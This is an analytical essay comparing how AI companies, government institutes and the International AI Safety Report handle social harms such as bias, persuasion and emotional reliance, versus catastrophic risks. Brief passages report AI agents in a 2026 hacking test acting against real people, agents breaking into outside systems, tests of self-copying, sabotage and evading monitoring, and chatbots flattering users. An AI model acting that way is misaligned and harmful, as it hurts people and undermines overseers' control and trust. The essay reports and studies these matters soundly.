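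Part of this gap exists because some harms are harder to measure before release than others. A company can test whether a model helps to design a weapon, but not whether it will erode trust in newspapers over five years. Some social harms can be measured before release, though, so whether to set limits on them is a decision about priorities. For example, Google could set a maximum difference in error rates between dialects and refuse to release a speech model that exceeded it.

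### The criticism that safety work still tests parts

Some researchers think the field remains too focused on models. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) studied disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but NASA did not act on the warning. In their view, AI developers risk repeating this mistake when they treat safety as a property of the model and neglect rushed schedules, poor incentives and managers who don't want bad news.

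Kroll and colleagues' criticism applies to AI ethics as well as AI safety, because a fairness score describes a component just as an alignment score does. One of their examples is a program that American health providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care they needed. The developers had worried about bias but missed it because the fault lay in the choice of what to predict. Kroll and colleagues also object to auditing and documentation that focus on the model when nobody has shown that these practices make anyone safer. This objection could extend to model cards.

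Others reached similar conclusions. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Delft University's Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab criticised the dominance of technical approaches. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems* adds that current evaluations miss harms that develop over long relationships between people and AI. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) still found many evaluations that were purely or mainly technical. They also describe an exception, an American government programme called ARIA, which combined model testing, red teaming and field testing in one evaluation, so testing more than the model is at least feasible.

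*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveyed peer-reviewed research and found that safety researchers study many risks besides extinction. This is a good reply to critics who say the field cares only about extinction, but researchers can study many risks while examining only the model. The survey itself calls for more research on what a sociotechnical approach would mean for AI safety.

A better defence of capability tests is that some harms are too large to discover only after they happen. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, society would want to know before it did. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" and from hypothetical future inventions, especially when it diverts attention from how risk arises in real systems. Yet in their own discipline, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident but has not done so yet. A model that can break into computer networks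 fits that definition before it has harmed anyone. Their point about organisations still holds, because whether the hazard leads to an accident depends partly on who can use the model and who checks its activity.

### How far the two communities meet

Weidinger and colleagues hoped their framework would help the two communities coordinate, because advances in generative AI were bringing their concerns together. They largely succeeded on shared topics, since the same three layers work for stereotypes, misinformation and biological weapons. Loss of control fits the framework less well. The 2023 list of harms mentions systems "circumventing meaningful human control", but the detailed entries under that heading are about manipulation, overreliance and the use of people's likeness or work without consent. Rauh and colleagues' definition of the same category no longer mentions control. The agents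 that broke into outside systems in 2026 would be hard to place on the list, because it describes cyberattacks as something malicious users do with AI.

The evidence of collaboration is mixed. The 2023 paper's 13 authors and the 2024 review's 16 all worked at Google DeepMind. Neither paper lists Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda or Victoria Krakovna as an author, though *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names all three among the laboratory's safety researchers. Krakovna did co-write the agenda by Curtis and colleagues, which lists her under the Future of Life Institute. That agenda's 14 authors come from universities, nonprofits and research institutes, which makes it clearer evidence of collaboration than Google's own papers. Disagreement also exists within the company, since Andrew Smart, who co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*, works at Google Research.

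The case does not pass the test of shared priorities. The evaluation framework can include any harm but doesn't rank them, and Google has given severe risks their own thresholds and plans. The evaluation framework also leaves open who should decide what is safe enough. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that these judgements should come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. Google writes its Frontier Safety Framework itself and involves outsiders "where required or appropriate".

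## Research on social harms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough. Both companies describe catastrophic risk as a central concern, and both have also published research on discrimination and on how chatbots affect their users. If the AI ethics and AI safety communities have grown closer anywhere, they should have done so at these two companies, which fund both kinds of research.

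### Fairness to applicants and to users

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether Anthropic's Claude 2.0 would treat two people differently if only their race, gender or age differed. They had a language model write questions about 96 kinds of decision, checked them by hand and kept 70 kinds. The questions ranged from granting parole to accepting a returned purchase, and "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Filling in each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 questions.

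Anthropic's 2023 paper "Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" compared Claude 2.0's decisions about each demographic group with its decisions about a 60-year-old white man. Scores are in log odds, where zero means no difference. If Claude has a 50% chance of deciding in his favour, a score of +1 means a 73% chance for the other group. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when only a name suggested the person's race.

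Adding a few sentences to the question removed most of the effect. One of the best additions told Claude that discrimination was illegal, and another asked it to decide as if it had never seen the person's demographic details. The average score fell to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%, and Claude's other judgements barely changed.

All nine authors worked at Anthropic, but much of their method came from research on discrimination. In an audit study, researchers send employers applications that are identical except for a detail such as the name. Tamkin and colleagues applied the same idea to a model. They had a language model write the tests, a technique taken from earlier work on concerning behaviour in models. Claude 2.0 had been on the market since July, so the study came too late to affect its release. The study's remedies were also sentences for customers to add to their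 prompts, rather than changes to Claude.

OpenAI's researchers studied bias against chatbot users themselves. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) points out that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. Because ChatGPT can remember a user's first name, the researchers gave models the same requests under different names and had another language model look for harmful stereotypes in the answers. They tested six OpenAI models on 66 kinds of task, using millions of conversations. In the newer models, harmful stereotypes appeared in under 1% of cases on every task. They were most common in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reinforcement learning, which safety researchers had helped develop as a way to train models on human preferences, had considerably reduced the bias.

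Some of these authors did come from AI ethics. Adam Kalai had co-written a well-known 2016 paper on gender stereotypes in how software represents words, and David Robinson had co-founded Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights. OpenAI said it had made the method part of its standard tests and that the results would inform release decisions. This was a firmer commitment than Anthropic had made about its own test, although OpenAI did not name a rate of stereotyping that would stop a release.

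### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains Claude partly by having it criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let about 1,000 members of the American public propose principles online and vote on each other's. The researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own list. The two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories.

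Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth ran the vote. They had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that seeks to give the public more say over new technology. People from the nonprofit and Anthropic turned the votes into principles, and Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models. The paper appeared at FAccT, an AI ethics conference, where researchers in that field could judge it.

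This project also has the clearest link to a product. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) reports that Anthropic compared the public's principles with its own and made some changes. By the time it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it had added a principle about disability rights from the exercise.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, treats the project as a step towards more democratic AI but notes that it is a kind of majority rule. A principle that matters greatly to 50 deaf participants could fail because the other 950 have no opinion on it. The participants also had no control over which of their principles Anthropic used for Claude, and the company could have used none of them.

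### Loneliness, dependence and judgement

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the emotional effects of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. They also ran a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. The effect of voice depended on how people felt at the start and how long they used it.

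Heavier users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier, but the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The MIT researchers specialise in human-computer interaction, a field with many connections to AI ethics but its own conferences and methods.

OpenAI changed its procedures that year. In April it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and then said that such behaviour could block a future release. In October it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. Both changes fit the study's concerns, but it is hard to tell how much the research contributed, because users had complained loudly about the flattery and by October a family was suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide.

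An experiment from outside OpenAI used random assignment to avoid the problem that heavy ChatGPT users are self-selected. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and some explained that without it they had asked other people for help. The results were only narrowly significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.03 and 0.02), so a replication would be useful.

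*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main study of 2026, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might undermine users' judgement about what is true, what matters or what to do. Claude sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but at that rate a service with 10 million conversations a day could still have thousands of them daily. They were more common when people asked about relationships, and the problem had grown over time.

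Users rated the riskier conversations higher, so a company that trained its chatbot to please users could make it worse for them. Anthropic therefore has an ethical reason to act on the finding, but also a commercial reason to ignore it.

AI ethics researchers have long written about manipulation and autonomy, but the study summarized in Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) came largely from AI safety. The summary credits the work to Anthropic's Alignment team, which mostly studies whether models behave as intended. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written a 2025 paper on how humanity might gradually lose control as AI takes over more of its decisions. The summary also links to a July 2026 feature that helps people reflect on how they use Claude. The feature fits the findings, but the link alone doesn't show that the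 study led to it.

### What happened to the teams

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team began with one person, Deep Ganguli, who came from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and had a doctorate in computational neuroscience. It had three members when the work with Huang began in 2023. According to Field, it had nine by December 2025, in a company of more than 2,000 people. Few of the members Field describes had worked in AI ethics before. One had studied how babies learn concepts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*, Huang had worked at DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute. Alex Tamkin, who led the discrimination study, had moved to the Alignment team.

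In March 2026, Anthropic combined the team with its economists and its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, to form the Anthropic Institute. The institute had about 30 people at its launch, according to The Decoder. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now led both the people who study chatbot users and the people who study cyberattacks. The challenges that the announcement listed for the institute to study included jobs, new threats, the values of AI systems and AI that improves itself, but not discrimination or privacy.

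The team continued to publish, however. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), 2,192 people responded in March, and 624 of them responded again in September.

Field writes that OpenAI had no direct equivalent of this team. In 2026 it lost specialists in both ethics and safety. Chloé Bakalar, its head ethicist, left in July after less than a year. *OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn’t Replaced* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist. OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams dealt with it.

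OpenAI explained its changes to safety work in much the same way. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems and a co-author of the study on users' names, left that summer too. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

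OpenAI's explanation could be right. Someone who works alongside a model's developers can raise a problem months before launch, while a separate team may only see the finished product. But someone whose main job is building the model has less reason to object to it, and if nobody objects, outsiders will find it harder to tell who was responsible for doing so. In October OpenAI also fired three safety researchers for an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

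### The charge of absorption

Critics suspect that companies adopt the language of AI ethics but leave out its criticism of companies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, accuses AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones. Companies can then decide how much risk the public should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West were writing mainly about military AI, but a company could do the same with "fairness" or "wellbeing". AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues more broadly that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, as well as whether ChatGPT is useful.

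The companies' choice of subjects gives the charge some support. Their studies cover how a model treats applicants and users, but not how much data labelers earn, whether writers agreed to the use of their books, or whether a company should have released a product at all. Anthropic's wellbeing study may well be accurate, but it suits the company because it focuses on users' habits rather than how much they use the product. Zhao and colleagues, who were not selling a chatbot, tested what happens when people stop using one.

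Anthropic also has to approve the team's work before publication. Ganguli told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" and that executives had always supported the team, but outsiders cannot know which studies were never started or never released.

The charge is less fair to some of the individual papers. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that governments and societies, not companies alone, should decide whether to use models for high-stakes decisions. Huang and Siddarth's project was about who should write the rules. Both papers acknowledged the company's power, but neither gave outsiders a lasting share of it.

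The best argument for doing this research inside AI companies is that insiders can see and change things that outsiders, such as university researchers, can't. Anthropic's researchers built Clio, a tool that sorts Claude conversations into topics while protecting users' privacy. They used it to find a network of spam bots that the company's automatic filters had missed. They published the failure, and Anthropic improved its detection of coordinated misuse and made Clio part of its safety monitoring.

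Laboratories could share the data, though. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of the data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer questions they chose themselves. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed studies of Claude's users, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups did their own analysis. This weakens the case for leaving such research to employees, although Anthropic still controls access.

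Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that researchers who see only the conversation have to guess at its effect on society. If Claude drafts a message ending a friendship, the log may not show whether the user sent it or regretted it. Zhao and colleagues measured changes in people's social lives in their experiment, without needing any company's logs.

Influence is harder to share, and insiders have less of it than the reply suggests. Most members of the Societal Impacts team wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its models and products. Ganguli met the chief science officer every month but did not regularly speak to the chief executive. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* now promises to turn findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and better products. The bot network shows that this can happen, but it depends on executives agreeing. The reply is a good answer to the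 claim that the research is only for show, but it doesn't answer AI Now's objection that the executives get to choose.

### Topics, people and priorities

The two companies pass the test of shared topics because safety researchers at Anthropic studied users' autonomy, and both companies used techniques from AI safety to measure or reduce bias. They only partly pass the test of collaboration. OpenAI hired people from fairness research and worked with MIT, and Anthropic ran a joint project with a nonprofit and then hired its co-founder. These were real collaborations, but each took place on terms the company had accepted, and few of Anthropic's researchers on social harm came from AI ethics.

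Anthropic and OpenAI do not give social harms the same priority as catastrophic risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the rules that can hold back a dangerous model, and left it to other policies. When Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 2.0 disfavoured older people, they published advice on how to word questions, but when the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, it added stricter safeguards before releasing the model in May 2025.

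## The British and American government safety institutes

Governments don't sell chatbots, so they have less reason than AI companies to avoid awkward questions about them. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to test the most advanced AI systems. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and critics feared that governments were losing interest in social harms. The British institute did stop publishing work on bias, but it has published more on how chatbots influence people since the name change than before.

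### A broad remit in Britain

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it four subjects to test: abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and societal impacts. The last included much of the AI ethics agenda, with privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination listed beside manipulation, psychological harm and damage to democracy. The institute would not regulate companies, certify a system as safe or decide whether anyone could release it.

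The British institute's first published work on society was about bias. Its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with varied interests, hobbies and personalities, then asked a language model, playing the part of the teenager's friend, to recommend a career (AI Safety Institute, 2024). They compared the advice when they changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

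The researchers chose careers because they affect earnings, so the bias has a measurable cost. However, they prepared the study as a demonstration for the summit and reported figures for only one profile, so it can't show how often models give such advice.

By then the institute had already said it would next concentrate on how AI affects people's minds and beliefs, and it had put Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, in charge of its work on society. In May 2024 it published test results for several leading models, covering hacking, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that the results left out bias and misinformation.

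### The change of name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

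Hogarth's account is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding document, which promised tests for discrimination. Kyle's is closer to the truth, since the institute had published its bias study a year earlier and had not followed it up. But the announcement made it much harder for the institute's researchers to return to the subject later.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical solutions to discrimination. Funding solutions doesn't replace testing new models before release, which the institute was in a position to do, though the division of labour was reasonable on paper. In July 2026 the government broke up Kyle's old department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute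 to the Cabinet Office and gave online safety and disinformation to the culture department, but did not specify which department would take over the work on bias.

Both communities objected to the renaming. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now was more worried about the renamed institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, because it considers advanced models too vulnerable to attack for military use.

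The third objection came from the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for rules on catastrophic risk. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It explained that "safety" covers harm in general, while "security" usually implies an attacker. An institute that took its new name literally might neglect a system that went wrong without anyone attacking or misusing it.

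### What the institute dropped, kept and started

That last fear did not come true. Kyle warned in his letter that risks could come "from the models themselves", and the institute later tested whether models can copy themselves, sabotage research or evade monitoring.

The AI Security Institute's public list of posts allows a rough comparison of its work before and after it was renamed. It published 25 posts between February 2024 and the renaming, and 72 from then until 26 October 2026. It filed one of the first 25 under "human influence" and at least four of the later 72, so the share hardly changed. At least ten posts in 2026 were mainly about hacking or defending against it. None of the 72 later posts mentions bias, fairness or discrimination in its title or summary.

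| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Tests of career advice and image generators | No posts |
| Persuasion and political information | A stated aim | Large experiments and a survey of voters |
| Emotional reliance | A study of whether people want humanlike AI | Surveys and randomised trials |
| Work and public services | A call for grant proposals | Grants, a new team and a pilot study of productivity |
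| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a main subject | A new team and a way to measure AI's help with fraud |
| Hacking, weapons and loss of control | Tests from the start | The largest share of posts |

The largest of these projects concerned political persuasion. *How do AI models persuade?*, by researchers from the AI Security Institute and four universities, describes three experiments with over 76,000 participants. Each participant rated a political statement, talked with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the models to argue for one of 707 positions using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or giving facts. They compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

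Telling a model to give facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. If the simple instruction moved opinion by 8 points, the instruction to use facts would move it by about 10. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, although fears about AI and elections have often centred on such tailoring. Training a small model on examples of successful persuasion could make it as persuasive as a much larger one.

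The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, though this doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. The researchers suggest that a model may run out of reliable facts when it puts many into a conversation.

It isn't clear how many people would sit through such a conversation outside an experiment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes another study in which people researched political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search, and both groups ended up about equally well informed. Together, the studies suggest that a chatbot built to persuade could do some harm, but that ordinary chatbots weren't making voters noticeably less informed.

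The same publication covers emotional reliance. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day. The researchers also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, the forum received over 30 times its usual number of posts per hour. Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, depression or lost sleep. People who post during outages are probably among the service's keenest users, so the posts are weak evidence of how common such dependence is.

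The AI Security Institute's work on "societal resilience", meaning how well institutions cope as AI spreads, was new in 2025. Its *Navigating the uncharted* set out four priorities for the new team, which were emotional dependence, fraud, unstable financial markets, and overreliance on AI in services such as power grids. The institute was still recruiting for its work on society in June 2026, and its job advertisement *Research Engineer* lists crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and manipulation among the team's subjects. The institute also supported ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), a study published the next month on how chatbots respond to extremist ideas.

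Most of the remaining subjects are harms that could affect almost anyone or disrupt the whole country. The missing subject is unfair treatment of particular groups, the central concern of AI ethics. The December 2025 publication also sets aside "diffuse economic or environmental effects", although the environmental harm from large models was one of the main complaints in "Stochastic Parrots".

The institute's grants are better evidence of collaboration. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards in April 2025, two months after the renaming. The recipients include Gina Neff, a sociologist who studies AI at work, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies how society governs new technology. Neff's project is about how workplaces can guard against AI's risks. Stilgoe's team is studying how to stop AI from using a photograph to work out where someone is.

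The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had much more money behind it than the 20 awards. The institute and its partners had raised £27 million for the project by February 2026, while the awards were worth up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. Some of the £27 million came from outside the government, and the smaller awards were only meant to get projects started.

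### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST already worked on fairness, one of AI ethics' main concerns. Its voluntary guide to AI risk, published in January 2023, treated fairness as part of trustworthiness. The institute ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits.

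In practice, the American institute's testing resembled Britain's. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, concentrating on biology, hacking and software development. Neither government made discrimination a main subject of these tests, even though the Biden administration had made civil rights part of its AI policy.

NIST changed course after Donald Trump returned to office. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in WIRED's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* that NIST had sent the consortium's members a new agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". In the old agreement, it had encouraged them to look for discrimination by gender, race,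 age or wealth. NIST also removed work on labelling synthetic content, which is closely related to the watermarking that both sides of the pause letter dispute had wanted.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the American institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also at NIST. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main contact for voluntary testing and to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to resist foreign rules that the administration considered a burden on American companies, a task with no equivalent at the British institute.

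The center still worked on bias, but the word now meant something else. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. One test measured how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government, and DeepSeek's models did so more often. The test is legitimate and may well interest misinformation researchers, but it doesn't measure whether a model gives worse career advice to poorer teenagers.

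CAISI continued to work with the British institute in 2026. In July they jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

### India and the international network

Other governments have made different choices. India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 and planned to spread the work across universities and other partners. The institute is part of a government programme on "safe and trusted" AI, whose first eight projects included work on reducing bias in healthcare, measuring fairness and auditing algorithms. These projects would look more familiar to a researcher at FAccT than anything the British institute has published since early 2024.

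India's example shows that a body with "safety" in its name can put fairness near the centre of its work. It is weaker evidence that a single institute can do everything, since the Indian projects mostly develop tools and methods, while the British and American institutes test powerful new models before release. Companies give them this early access voluntarily, and most of the leading companies are American. The British and American governments have the best access but have shown the least interest in using it to look for discrimination.

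The institutes also meet as a group. Computer Weekly reported that ten countries and the European Union signed a statement on cooperation in AI safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. In July 2025 the British institute reported on a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, so the network has worked on a privacy problem as well as security.

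The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members met in Seoul again in July 2026. The new name suits members with different priorities, because governments can agree on how to run a reliable test without agreeing on which harms to test for. Not every institute has dropped "safety" from its name, though. In May 2026 the British institute signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

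### Expertise and the case for security

Before Britain's safety institute existed, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, and Ewa Luger criticised its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written in autumn 2023, they objected that the taskforce was looking almost entirely for technical experts. They argued that good engineering could not make up for not knowing who would use a technology, and pointed out that engineers had once designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, which left women more likely to die in accidents.

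Vallor and Luger also applied the argument to security. They wrote that nobody can design a safe laboratory for dangerous germs without knowing what mistakes tired people make. An incident at the institute illustrated this in 2026, when AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute had to examine how it ran and supervised its tests, as well as why the model had behaved that way.

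The institute has partly answered this criticism. In its founding document, it promised to build on BRAID, the research programme that Vallor and Luger direct, and it later hired behavioural and social scientists. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, includes plans for interviews and field observations, and borrows accident-analysis methods from aviation and nuclear power. Vallor and Luger thought these kinds of knowledge were missing, although the institute applies them to a narrower range of harms.

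They also asked who gets to decide which harms are "significant", a question that adding more social scientists can't settle. Kyle claimed in his letter that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an institute, but he offered no evidence. The institute is good at surveys and could have used one to test the claim.

The best argument for specialising is that a limited staff should start with the dangers that only a government can examine. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require secret knowledge, while a university can test a model's career advice with an ordinary account. The threat was also growing quickly. The institute found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and models' success in tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

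This is a good reason for the institute to spend most of the budget on security, but not to exclude bias from its work altogether. The institute sees some models before their public release, while universities usually have to wait. Once it has a model for a month of hacking tests, adding the career advice test would cost little, and the company could correct the fault before any teenager asked for advice.

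### Ministers and researchers

The timing and the objections suggest that the renamings were not a victory for AI safety over AI ethics. The British institute moved away from work on bias in 2024, when its staff were choosing subjects after discussions with industry and academics. That decision may reflect the priorities of the people it hired. A minister then made the exclusion official. Both the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for AI Policy, whose main concern was catastrophic risk, criticised the change.

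The American case is clearer, because NIST's new agreement deleted both "AI safety" and "AI fairness". Researchers in both communities lost official support for their work. This was an obvious occasion for Häggström's proposed alliance against the accelerationists, but the two communities didn't develop a shared programme. In Britain, the three critics responded separately. One worried about the shift towards national security, another about military use and the third about dangers that involve no attacker.

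A future British government could lift the restriction on work on bias. If the institute still ran no tests for discrimination, the reason would have to be its researchers' priorities rather than ministers' decisions.

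## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where countries agreed to support a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. Governments disagreed about which harms to test for, but they could still ask scientists to summarise the evidence on all of them. The first editions covered discrimination and privacy as well as weapons and loss of control, and researchers from both AI ethics and AI safety worked on them. But the 2026 edition has no sections on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment.

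### Who commissions and writes it

Britain, as host of the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce the report, and its AI Safety Institute supplied the secretariat. According to the UK government (2025), this arrangement will last until the participating countries agree on a permanent home.

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. AI was changing too fast for a yearly volume, so an update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reviewed new capabilities and risks that October. A second update with the same title (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management in November. *International AI Safety Report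 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

A team of independent researchers writes the text, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. In 2026 the reviewers included OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The writers decide which comments to use. They summarise existing research and do not recommend policies.

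Governments have some influence through the panel, which helped shape the scope of the interim edition. By 2026 the panel's role was to give "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel for the January 2025 edition but is not among the 29 countries listed for 2026.

A government could support the report without committing to its contents. The January 2025 edition has a section on bias, and Peter Kyle co-signed a foreword to it shortly before he ruled bias out of the British institute's work.

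### What each edition covers

The table shows which risks have their own section. A risk without one may still come up elsewhere. The table omits the November 2025 update because it is organised by type of safeguard.

| Risk | Interim, May 2024 | Full, January 2025 | Update, October 2025 | Full, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
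| Environment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Market concentration | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Labour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Biology and hacking | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Monitoring and control | Yes |
| Human autonomy | No | No | AI companions | Yes |

The balance between the remaining subjects also changed. In January 2025, 45% of the pages on individual risks dealt with systemic risks, a heading that covers labour, privacy, the environment and other effects of widespread use. That share fell to 24% in 2026, while malicious use rose from 30% to 51% and loss of control from 11% to 16%.

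The report still covers some social harms. The 2026 edition has a section on jobs and a new one on human autonomy, which covers overreliance on AI and companion chatbots. The section on criminal uses of AI discusses fake sexual images at length. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them without their consent. The vast majority of "nudify" apps explicitly target women. The report also still discusses AI's electricity use, but in the chapter on capabilities, as a possible limit on how fast companies can train larger models.

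### Why the 2026 edition is narrower

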